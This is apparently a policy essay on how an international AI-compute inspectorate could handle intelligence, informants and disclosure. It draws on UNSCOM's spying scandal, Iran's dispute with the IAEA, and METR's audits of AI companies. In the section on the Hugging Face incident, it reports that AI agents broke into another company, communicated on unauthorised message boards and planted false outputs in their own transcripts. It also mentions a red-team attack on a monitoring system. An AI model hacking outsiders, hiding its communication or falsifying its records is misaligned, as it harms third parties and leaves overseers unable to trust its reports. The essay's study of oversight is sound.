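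Negotiators could require the Director-General, before disclosing information, to give written reasons to a small panel of technically trained reviewers, at least one of them from a country outside the council. The panel would have a few hours to object. If that were too slow, the Director-General could act alone and explain the decision within a day. A later review could not undo the disclosure, but the prospect of dismissal might deter a careless or partisan one.

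### Intelligence and informants

The body receives some secrets from governments that spy on one another. Under originator control, a recipient needs the supplier's consent before passing information on. Scher and colleagues note that this rule can keep information even from oversight bodies.

Suppose B intercepts a message about undeclared chips in A and gives it to the body only to help it choose where to inspect. The body sends a team but does not show A or C the message. If the team finds the chips, the body can report the inspectors' own count as evidence without exposing B's source. Scher and colleagues cite a nuclear precedent, in which the IAEA called for a special inspection in North Korea after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium production.

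The method works badly when the inspectors find nothing. The body then holds an accusation that A cannot see or answer, and it knows only what B chose to share. B might have passed on a message that incriminated A and withheld another that explained it. A sensible rule would therefore let the body act on secret intelligence but not find a violation on that basis alone. It would also require B, when handing over the message, to agree to a summary that A and the reviewers may read.

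Originator control should also be limited to intelligence that states volunteer, and should not cover the declarations and logs that the agreement requires them to provide. If it covered everything a state supplied, A could forbid the body to tell B about a gap in A's own chip logs.

Informants can go to prison, so they need more protection than governments do. Article X(2) of MIRI's draft, which largely repeats the website's *Article X*, covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers, along with relatives and close associates who help them or are at risk. They may report anonymously. Non-disclosure agreements cannot stop them from reporting, and member states must offer them asylum, travel documents and a safe route out. Scher and colleagues added these provisions because the nuclear safeguards system does not protect informants from government retaliation.

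The draft allows disclosure of an informant's identity only when "strictly necessary", but does not specify who decides whether it is. The penalties it refers to for unauthorised disclosure, such as sanctions and the surrender of hardware, suit states but make little sense for a CTB employee who leaks a name.

Removing an informant's name may not be enough to protect them. If 200 people worked at a site but only five were on duty during a hidden run, an accurate description of that night would reduce the list of suspects to five. The body could instead treat the report like an intercept, asking for a whole month of records from several sites and finding the run for itself. This would take longer, and A might destroy evidence in the meantime. But if an informant went to prison, probably no one else in that country would come forward.

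### Acting on the missing chip-hours

Inspectors will seldom have proof when they must decide whom to tell. Baker and colleagues suggest a graduated response to ambiguous findings. In its early steps, such as a request for clarification, the body need only speak to A. Later steps, such as pausing the suspect computers, are harder to keep private, especially as they also favour having several parties approve any enforcement action. The body could therefore tell more parties as the response becomes more severe.

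The body can make some checks without disclosing anything. When it finds 576,000 chip-hours missing from A's logs, it can consult its own power readings before telling anyone. Suppose that 5 of every 100 such gaps conceal a forbidden run, and the chips were busy in all 5 of these and in 19 of the other 95. If the readings show busy chips, the chance of a forbidden run rises from 5 per cent to 5 in 24, or about 21 per cent.

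Whether a 21 per cent chance justifies an immediate warning depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. If a delayed warning of a real run would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the body should warn B once the chance exceeds 10 per cent. The governments would have to negotiate that ratio, and they should do it before anyone knows whose logs have a gap.

| Who hears first | Main benefit | Main danger | Safeguards needed |
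|---|---|---|---|
| B alone, at once | B gains time, and A cannot hide evidence | B acts on a false alarm, and A later loses trust in the body | Strict criteria fixed in advance, approval by more than one official, notice to A after a set delay, later review |
| A, with a deadline | An innocent cause can stay private | A prepares a false story | A short deadline, preserved records, automatic notice to B if the answer fails |
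| A and B together | Neither can accuse the body of favouring the other | B reacts before A has answered | One agreed text for both, little detail about the site, a pause on countermeasures |

Asking A first is reasonable if the deadline is short. If the deadline were 48 hours instead of the five days in MIRI's draft, the total would reach 614,400 chip-hours, and B would have about four days left, rather than one, before the missing hours could add up to a banned run. The body should make A commit to its power, network and job records for the whole month before it tells A which hours are in question. A's explanation would then have to match records that A could no longer change.

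If the power readings show that the chips were busy, it is better for the body to tell A and B together. Under Article XI of the draft, a government that raises a concern must likewise notify the accused party while it informs the Director-General and the council. The body should tell B that the gap could hide a reportable run but not a banned one, and should withhold the size of the site. It would be justified in telling B alone only if it had specific evidence, beyond a gap in the logs, that A was about to destroy records or use a model against B.

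Each option needs a log of disclosures and of decisions not to disclose. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study an expert who publishes one test and can secretly run others, then reveal only the convenient results. If the audience knows how many extra tests the expert could have run, the expert can reveal that many results to show that it has hidden none. If the audience is unsure enough of the number, suspicion can weaken even an honest report. Unlike this expert, a neutral body should not want to influence the audience's decision, but B cannot be certain of the body's motives.

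The body could therefore number every test and disclosure, and send all members a hash of the log each hour, whether or not it had added an entry. The regular timing would prevent A from noticing a confidential warning to B. After 90 days, reviewers would open the log, check it against the hashes and assess whether each decision met the criteria. They should be able to read everything except the names of informants and any intelligence whose supplier refused consent, and the log should record each refusal.

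If A privately explains that its military used the hours for permitted work, the body can check the claim and tell B only that it has accepted a confidential explanation. B may not like the answer, but it will know that reviewers from other countries can examine the decision within three months. If they find that the body accepted such explanations from A and rejected similar ones from B, B will have evidence of bias that it could not have got from the findings alone.

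## Whether a neutral custodian can be kept from serving one side

A body's disclosure log shows only what its staff recorded. Information can also leave by routes that the head of the body does not know about, as apparently happened at the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM). The Security Council created UNSCOM in 1991, after the Gulf War, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It worked in Iraq until December 1998, and for about three of those years the United States used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop.

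### Why UNSCOM relied on governments

The Security Council expected Iraq to declare its weapons and UNSCOM to check the list. By the summer of 1991 Iraq was plainly hiding much of what it had, and UNSCOM had few means of finding it. Scott Ritter, a former intelligence officer in the US Marines, joined UNSCOM that September to set up a unit that would collect and assess information. His interview in the *Yale-UN Oral History* (Ritter 1998), given after he resigned, shows that governments did much of this work.

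The United States flew U-2 spy planes over sites that UNSCOM chose, and paid for the flights. The film went to Washington, where American analysts examined it and sent UNSCOM prints and written reports. UNSCOM later obtained the film too, but it had only two photo interpreters, according to a chapter in the Carnegie Endowment's *Iraq* (2002) by Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997. From 1995, with American approval, UNSCOM took rolls of film to Israel, whose analysts had more experience searching for mobile weapons.

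Israel had earlier tried to send intelligence to the inspectors through the United States. But American rules, a form of originator control, prohibited passing on another country's intelligence unless US sources confirmed it. According to Ritter, the material piled up in Washington and never reached the inspectors.

Governments also supplied most of the people. The important posts went largely to Americans and Britons, because their governments offered the best experts. The UN paid Ritter at first, but its staffing rules prevented UNSCOM from hiring him, so from July 1995 the US Department of Defense paid him on a contract it had to extend every six months. UNSCOM sent bundles of documents that inspectors had seized to France, Russia, Britain and the United States for translation. It kept the most sensitive papers in New York, but friendly governments provided the translators there too.

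The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia ran an office in Bahrain called Gateway, which briefed inspection teams on their way into Iraq and helped to debrief them afterwards. The four governments analysed the results at home. The Americans showed satellite pictures only to American inspectors until UNSCOM's staff threatened to do without the office. According to Ritter, Russian, French and Chinese inspectors also told their governments what they saw at Gateway, and those governments told Iraq.

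### The eavesdropping

In 1996 Ekeus approved missions in which inspectors carried radio scanners into Iraq. The inspectors recorded the coded communications of the forces that guarded Saddam Hussein, because the same forces were moving weapons to hide them from inspectors. Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* reproduces a January 1999 Washington Post article in which US and UN officials said that inspectors delivered the recordings by hand to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. The officials said the United States took over in March 1998, replacing the scanners with automatic equipment that sent the intercepts to its National Security Agency (NSA).

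UNSCOM's access to the results was poor throughout. In a September 1996 memo quoted by Gellman (1999), Ekeus complained to the head of the CIA that UNSCOM had seen none of the data from its first three missions. After the takeover, Washington let only two people at UNSCOM see the intercepts: Richard Butler, the Australian who had succeeded Ekeus, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but the NSA supplied partial ones. US officials said they passed on everything relevant to the inspections and kept the rest, including material that might help destabilise the Iraqi government. UNSCOM could not check this, and its officials grew so suspicious that the Americans arranged a visit to NSA headquarters to show them the raw material.

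The US government confirmed this operation in January 1999. Two months later, Gellman (1999) reported another, which UNSCOM had not approved. Since March 1996, UNSCOM had used a chain of radio relay stations to send pictures from its cameras at distant sites to Baghdad. The American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside to intercept messages between Iraqi army commanders. The messages were useful to US military planners but generally had nothing to do with banned weapons. UNSCOM's director of operations, an American colonel, clashed repeatedly with the engineer in charge, and the US government eventually recalled the colonel. An official said the United States had not wanted to depend on a multinational body for access to Iraqi communications.

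The evidence for the relay operation is weaker than the evidence for the scanners. Gellman relied on documents and unnamed officials, and the State Department would neither confirm nor deny the operation. Ekeus told Gellman that it could hardly be true, because Iraqi technicians kept taking the stations apart and would have noticed anything odd. By 2002 Ekeus was less categorical. In his Carnegie Endowment chapter, he mentioned "clumsy efforts" to use UNSCOM's listening arrangements for other purposes. He wrote that these efforts had harmed UNSCOM's credibility and gained the perpetrator nothing of value, but he did not name the perpetrator or mention the relays.

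Accounts also differ on what the heads of UNSCOM knew. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) quotes Butler as saying publicly that UNSCOM had "never conducted spying for anybody". According to associates, he said privately that if the relay story was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers". He may have believed his denial, since by Gellman's account the United States told neither chairman about the relays, although the CIA did tell Duelfer. Advisers to UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan said he had convincing evidence that UNSCOM had helped American intelligence, but his spokesman said the next day that he had none.

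Ritter and US officials agreed that inspectors had learned a great deal that had nothing to do with arms control. Ritter said this was because they had to study the forces that hid the weapons, and the officials called such information a by-product. They disagreed about the 1998 takeover. The officials said that portable scanners had put inspectors' lives at risk, while Ritter accused Washington of pushing Britain and Israel out to gain sole control. Vest and Madsen (1999) report that Ritter also claimed only staff with American security clearances could take part afterwards.

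The United States therefore obtained and kept intelligence from an operation that UNSCOM had started. The public record does not show that UNSCOM's chairmen agreed to help overthrow the Iraqi government, but that made little difference to UNSCOM's future. It left Iraq just before American and British air strikes in December 1998 and never returned. In the Carnegie Endowment volume, Joseph Cirincione judges that UNSCOM lost the Security Council's support because of the reported spying, which hastened its end. The council was already badly divided over Iraq, so UNSCOM might have lost that support anyway.

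### What its successor changed

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Hans Blix, who had led the IAEA until 1997, took charge in March 2000. His inspectors were UN employees, whereas many of UNSCOM's had stayed on their governments' payrolls. He also let governments give UNMOVIC intelligence but would not send them any in return. The Irish Times' *Blix offers assurances on 'spies'* reports that he changed the team's make-up and finances to avoid a repeat of the spying. The council also gave itself more control over UNMOVIC's chairman, which in the Washington Institute's view shifted attention from controlling Iraq to supervising the inspectors.

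UNMOVIC and the IAEA carried out 750 inspections at 550 sites between November 2002 and mid-March 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*, so independence from governments evidently did not stop inspectors from working quickly. No scandal like UNSCOM's followed, but this is weak evidence that the new rules worked. The inspections lasted less than four months, and the American operations in UNSCOM had stayed out of the news for about three years. Blix told reporters that he would send any spy home but could not promise that there were none. He added, in remarks carried by The Independent, that neither the KGB nor the CIA could give such an assurance.

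Staffing rules also could not stop governments from spying on UNMOVIC from outside. MacAskill reports in *Blix* that Blix later said he suspected someone had bugged him, and UNMOVIC delivered its instructions to inspectors by hand.

The one-way rule may have reduced how much intelligence governments were willing to give. Ekeus argued that an intelligence agency has to hear whether its tips were right so that it can tell which of its sources to believe. The Institute for Science and International Security called it shortsighted to ban inspectors from passing any information to governments, and credited two-way sharing with many of the successes of the 1990s. Before inspections resumed, Blix said in Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections* that his contacts with intelligence agencies had produced nothing significant. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, records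 that he found intelligence more useful once inspectors were in Iraq, and that in one case it led them to documents.

Iraq is a poor test of how much the rule hindered detection. An American-led search after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles of banned weapons, so inspectors would have had little to find even with a perfect exchange of intelligence. A country with a hidden programme would be a much harder test of the rule.

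### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors adopted a resolution against Iran, and the next day Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites. Iranian officials have since accused the agency of helping their enemies. In November 2026 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, told the Russian channel RT that the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, had become an "obedient agent" of those enemies and was giving them sensitive information. *Eslami Accuses IAEA Chief of Serving Iran’s Adversaries*, published by Al-Ahed News, a Lebanese outlet close to Iran's ally Hezbollah, presents the charge sympathetically.

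The evidence in that account is circumstantial. It cites the timing of the resolution and Iran's fear that others might exploit the agency's data, but identifies no leaked file, recipient or date. Iran has a more specific complaint about what Grossi says in public. In Washington in March 2026, he said that a new enrichment facility at Isfahan was underground and that the agency had not yet visited it. Iran's mission in Vienna warned that unauthorised disclosure of safeguards information could breach the agency's obligations, according to Iran International's *Iran mission to Vienna rebukes IAEA chief over nuclear disclosure remarks*. Grossi was mostly describing what the agency did not know, but his remarks still confirmed roughly where the facility was.

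Grossi has rejected the idea that the agency's reporting caused the war. Six days after the attack began, he told CNN that the agency had "no proof of a systematic effort" by Iran to build a nuclear weapon, which undercut the case for the attack. He could not easily prove that nobody had leaked anything. Information about an Iranian site could have reached Israel through a disloyal inspector, a government that had read it lawfully as a member of the Board, or Israel's own spies, and Iran could not tell from the result which it was.

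The agency has lost much of its access because of the dispute. Iran suspended cooperation by law in July 2025. In August 2026 Eslami said that inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the two sides had a protocol for wartime inspections, according to *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. Donald Trump has since twice threatened to strike another site, Pickaxe Mountain. Iran is still a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Eslami treats membership as a strategic question for Iran alone to decide.

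Iran would have a reason to keep inspectors out even if it trusted every one of them. An honest report from a bombed site would show the IAEA Board what had survived, which would also show the attackers where to aim next. MIRI's draft treaty would create the same problem because it includes a right to bomb data centres. An inspected party that expected an attack would want the inspecting body to stop reporting the location and condition of its sites, while the other parties would want those details more than ever.

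### Why secrecy can also bring evidence in

Iran's complaint suggests that an inspecting body should have as little as possible to do with intelligence agencies. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) gives a reason for it to work with them. A government that learns of a violation from an intercepted message often wants others to act on it, but stays silent because publishing the message would expose how the government got it. If the government can trust an international organisation to keep the message secret, the organisation can check the claim and act on it without revealing the source.

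A study of the IAEA used newly collected data on intelligence that governments disclosed and analyzed all known cases of nuclear proliferation. It found that when the agency became better at protecting intelligence, members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The increase in sharing is more direct evidence that better protection mattered, because the agency's wider inspection powers of the 1990s could have discouraged secret building on their own.

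More than 30 governments gave intelligence to UNSCOM, the UN commission that inspected Iraq's weapons programs, though fewer than five did so regularly. Some would discuss companies that had supplied Iraq only if UNSCOM kept the information from every other government, including allies. The Washington Institute considered UNSCOM's record of protecting such confidences crucial to its success. But UNSCOM protected the secrets of the governments that gave it intelligence much better than it protected Iraq's. An AI inspectorate could likewise protect the intercepts B gave it while B's technicians copied A's logs.

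Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that secrecy gives the states that supply intelligence a subtle influence over the organisation. That influence can distort its work even if every tip is true. Suppose countries A and B each hide ten clusters of chips. B's spies can find six of A's clusters, but A's spies can find only two of B's. A body that inspected only on tips would catch A three times as often, although both had cheated equally. The suppliers may also be selective about which violations they report. Carnegie and Carson's earlier article, *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare*, argues that states that enforce rules publicise violations selectively, because news of many violations can weaken the rules. The body could correct some of this bias by inspecting randomly chosen sites in both countries at the same rate.

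The agreement could set a rule between Blix's ban and the exchanges of the 1990s, allowing the body to tell B only whether inspectors had confirmed its tip. That would help B judge its source without revealing A's records. But B could send a guess about every warehouse in A and build a map from the answers, so the agreement would have to limit how many tips the body would answer.

### Which safeguard answers which failure

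| Failure | Safeguard | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Governments paid inspectors and could recall them | The body hires and pays its own staff on fixed contracts | A spy can apply for the job |
| Governments paid for flights and other essential services | Compulsory contributions from all members | Money may not buy skills that only one state has |
| One state's analysts chose what the body saw | The body keeps the raw data and analyses it in-house | The body may lack enough good analysts |
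| Technicians hid antennas in the relay stations | Both sides examine the equipment, and the body buys it from several makers | A few altered devices may escape notice |
| Iran alleged leaks that nobody could test | Access logs, and small differences between copies that identify a leaked one | Readers can pass on what they remember |
| A government used the body as cover | Penalties for the state as well as for individuals | A powerful state may block them |

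Independent funding did the least to protect UNSCOM. In its early years, Ekeus toured the Gulf states and other donors asking for money. Then a UN programme that began in late 1996 let Iraq sell oil and reserved part of the proceeds for inspections. Ritter said this ended UNSCOM's money worries. The United States took over the eavesdropping in 1998 anyway, when UNSCOM had enough money but still could not break Iraqi codes.

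In-house analysis would therefore give an AI inspectorate more protection, if it could pay enough to recruit the analysts. Even with analysts on staff, the work might not get done. Ritter complained that in UNSCOM's later years, U-2 and helicopter pictures accumulated with hardly anyone looking at them. The inspectorate would need enough staff to process everything it collected, or it should collect less.

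The relay stations are the most direct warning for AI, because several proposals depend on monitoring devices inside data centres. Suppose B builds 100 network taps and hides transmitters in five of them. If A takes apart 20 at random, it has only a 68 per cent chance of picking at least one altered tap. To reach 95 per cent, it would have to take apart about 45. These figures assume that A would recognise a transmitter, but if Gellman's account is right, Iraqi technicians opened the relay stations repeatedly without finding the antennas.

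Penalties for individual inspectors would not have deterred the technicians who built the relays, because they were following their government's orders. The inspectors and the Security Council bore the consequences of the affair, while Iraq went almost four years without inspections. An AI agreement could instead penalize the offending state by barring it from lending staff or supplying equipment for several years. The penalty should take effect automatically once independent reviewers confirm the misuse, because the offender could otherwise veto it on a council like the one in MIRI's draft.

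## What audits of AI companies show about control of evidence

When an AI company is audited, the company itself holds the evidence, whereas in Iraq the inspectors gathered it and governments took what they wanted from it. The company decides which outsiders may read its records and usually has a say in what they publish. So far these audits have relied on contracts and goodwill, without the sealed rooms and cryptographic commitments that engineers have proposed for states.

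Most of the published experience with auditing AI companies comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. According to Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it access and free use of their models.

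### From approval to redaction

METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 under a non-disclosure agreement. METR disclosed at the top of the resulting post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it. Readers therefore knew that OpenAI had approved the post, but not whether the company had changed anything in it.

Anthropic has used a different arrangement for its own risk reports. METR reads the passages that the public version leaves out, then says publicly whether it thinks Anthropic was right to withhold them. In the first of these reviews, METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) judged a later set against four criteria. For another report, METR saw five withheld passages and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.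 An inspecting body could likewise tell B whether A had good reasons to withhold something, without revealing what it was.

In early 2026 METR tried a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the company used them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that each company received a private report and decided which of its non-public facts METR could use. METR then wrote a public report, which the companies had no right to approve, and sent them a draft a week before publication.

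But any participant could leave silently before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started the exercise and dropped out. METR also mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected these choices.

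### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, without payment but with about $400,000 in free computing credits.

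OpenAI set the scope of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period covered as 7 to 13 July. According to METR, it began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The Redwood investigator, Greenblatt (2026), writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agreement excluded any assessment of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of the company's own investigation and planned remedies.

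These limits kept the investigators from tracing the origins of the behaviour. They could describe the agents' reasoning in detail but had little material to explain it. OpenAI's agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, but this was outside the investigation's scope. METR had argued in July that a serious investigation should examine how an agent's motives arose from its training and the conditions of its use, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

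OpenAI shared records from within the agreed period more freely. It supplied about 1,300 unredacted transcripts, which included the agents' step-by-step reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted. The first visit was supposed to last two days. OpenAI invited the investigators back to clear up questions about how it had compiled the data, and again after their second report noted that the data were incomplete. It then provided a fuller set of transcripts. The investigators seem to have obtained more evidence because they reported what was missing.

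The investigators still could not question the model responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and told them that its own researchers could not use it either. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was available, but Greenblatt estimates that it accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity. The investigators also had too many transcripts to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a commenter pointed out that the investigators had mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. OpenAI thus supplied the building, the evidence and the main tool for analysing it.

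The agents had also tampered with their own records, planting false outputs in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts. The investigators saw only small, easily noticed falsifications, and found no successful change to the original records from which OpenAI drew the transcripts. If an inspected party committed to such a log with a hash, the hash would not reveal entries that an AI agent had already falsified.

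OpenAI received a private report with over 100 extracts of the agents' raw reasoning. It allowed 30 of them in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. The agreement let METR describe the broad scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR states that, except where noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

OpenAI also published a technical report that drew on METR's work. It had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validate key findings. METR and Redwood did not see the report before publication, and checking it was outside their remit. Unlike the investigators, OpenAI could compare the two accounts before the public saw either.

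Another LessWrong commenter argued that nobody should call the investigation independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and refuse to invite the investigators again. The commenter wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident. METR concedes that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected its judgement while it drafted the report and negotiated redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. The published report was unflattering to OpenAI even though the company could redact it. The limits on scope probably protected OpenAI more than the redactions did, because they kept whole subjects out of the investigation.

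### Evaluators with desks inside the company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. OpenAI promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch article. In negotiations over terms, both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, according to a Reuters story carried in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

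Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues who work on safety.

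Under the arrangement, Anthropic keeps the records but gives more people the right to read them. Anthropic can presumably also monitor what the evaluators open on its machines. That may be harmless when the company wants the evaluators there, but a government under suspicion could use the same information to learn which records worried the inspectors.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly as long as it does not reveal the withheld material. Other evaluators have weaker rights under a three-tier system. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. METR is in the third tier, which has similar publication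 rights but much wider access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike banks, which don't choose their examiners, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators. The announced terms also make publication the main way to report bad news, which would not suit an urgent private warning.

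One METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. METR's *Updates* dates the resulting report to 22 October and says they found several new vulnerabilities. This fixed-length test gave METR less access than the standing access it has at Anthropic.

### A report without most of its best evidence

The hardest test of publication rights so far came in November, from a separate project that began before the embedded team arrived. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It saw internal measurements and interviewed staff, but according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, even the code names METR received for unreleased models were substitutes for the real ones.

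The headline result of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic, quoted in the report, said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its broad conclusions freely. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

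METR reported no sign of significant bottlenecks that would stop AI progress. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, as the blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. According to the same post, many people still changed their forecasts after the report. They were trusting METR, much as B would have to trust an inspecting body that reported only its findings.

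METR acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, according to a German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details might show other developers how to go faster and so increase the danger that worried METR.

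| Review | What METR could read | The company's power over publication | What the public did not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Sensitive information under a non-disclosure agreement | Approval of the whole post | Any way to tell what OpenAI had changed |
| Four companies, early 2026 | Internal models and their raw reasoning | Redaction of a company's own non-public facts, or silent exit | Some supporting details |
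| Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files | Redaction of any non-public information | Some figures and much of the quoted reasoning |
| Research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal measurements and staff interviews | Redaction of any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The last two reviews gave the company the same formal power but had very different results, probably because their subjects differed. OpenAI could let METR describe what its agents did without explaining how to build them, whereas a competitor would want to copy whatever made research faster. An AI agreement would have to answer questions about the size and purpose of training runs, and those answers are closer to the information a competitor would want to copy.

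### The auditor as a target

An auditor that works for several rival AI companies collects secrets from all of them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers who evaluate an unreleased model can see its output, and they refer to the model by a code name such as "playful-panda", even among themselves. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

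According to the policy, staff can leak information by denying that they have had access to something. If five companies have unreleased models and an evaluator denies having seen four of them, listeners can infer that it has seen the fifth. An inspecting body could leak information in the same way if it told B that it had no concerns about nine of A's sites but declined to comment on the tenth.

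Even so, METR came close to losing sensitive data twice in 2026. In March an attacker stole a key to public models from a researcher's personal server and used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks before METR noticed. In May METR accidentally opened a route into a database of unpublished results. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but someone had mistakenly put some output from sensitive models in it. An independent security researcher reported the flaw. Attackers had probed the same entry point, but METR (2026) believes they did not find the flaw or read any private data.

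METR appears to have faced criminals who wanted money and access to models. Intelligence agencies would be more patient and better equipped. A custodian can learn more from the May mistake, because confidentiality levels protect a record only if people put it in the right place. An auditor who reads records on the company's own machines, as the embedded team does, can lose less this way.

### What laws and recommendations add

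Miles Brundage and colleagues also make the case for deep access in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). They argue that public disclosure cannot replace audits because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. They recommend secure access to non-public information and grade audits by four levels of assurance, from a check of limited duration to continuous verification that can withstand deception. The six days at OpenAI were much nearer the bottom of that scale than the top, and an agreement between hostile states would need verification at the top.

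A law can impose duties on those who inspect records as well as on the company that owns them. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The article also allows a form of selective disclosure, in which the Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries only if they have a confidentiality agreement that guarantees adequate protection.

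Under Article 78 of the EU AI Act, when police, immigration or asylum authorities develop certain high-risk AI systems, the technical documents stay on their premises and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see them. A military data centre would need at least this much protection. But the EU can rely on its own courts and on authorities that accept one another's clearances, and neither exists between A and B.

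American states have legal powers that METR lacks. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face incident in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Outside evaluators may eventually get a firmer legal basis too. SB 813, a Californian bill, concerns independent verification organisations, which would assess AI developers. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, covers the bill in *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*.

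### From companies to states

METR needs a company's invitation, just as B would need A's consent to inspect, so METR's experience is more relevant to states than a court-ordered audit would be. But a company that turns METR away may still face a subpoena, while A would not have to obey one from any court. B can instead rely on reciprocity, closing its own sites if A closes its sites, whereas METR has little to withhold from a company except its endorsement.

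Who reads the evidence makes more difference than the lack of a court. Anthropic withheld evidence so that other developers could not use it, and it did not owe those developers an account of its research. Under an agreement, B would be both the competitor A feared and the party to which A owed proof. Anything A removed to protect itself from B would also be missing from the evidence B needed to decide whether to keep its own side of the agreement.

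Control over scope would be even more dangerous than control over redactions. If A could choose the dates, as OpenAI did, and limited the inspectors to one month, they would correctly report that the 576,000 missing chip-hours were too few for a banned run. Nobody would add them to an equal gap from the month before, although the two gaps together could have hidden a banned run. Inspectors would need the right to follow a gap into earlier and later months, and to other sites, without asking A to widen the terms.

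METR's right to describe what is missing would work well in an AI agreement. If A redacted the power readings for the missing hours, the body could tell B that it had seen them and that the finding depended on them. If A had refused to show them even to the inspectors, the body could report the refusal, and the agreement could treat it like a lost record. A would then have a reason to hand over more, as OpenAI did when the investigators pointed out gaps in its data. The agreement would also have to rule out a silent exit, because B would need to know at once that inspections had stopped.

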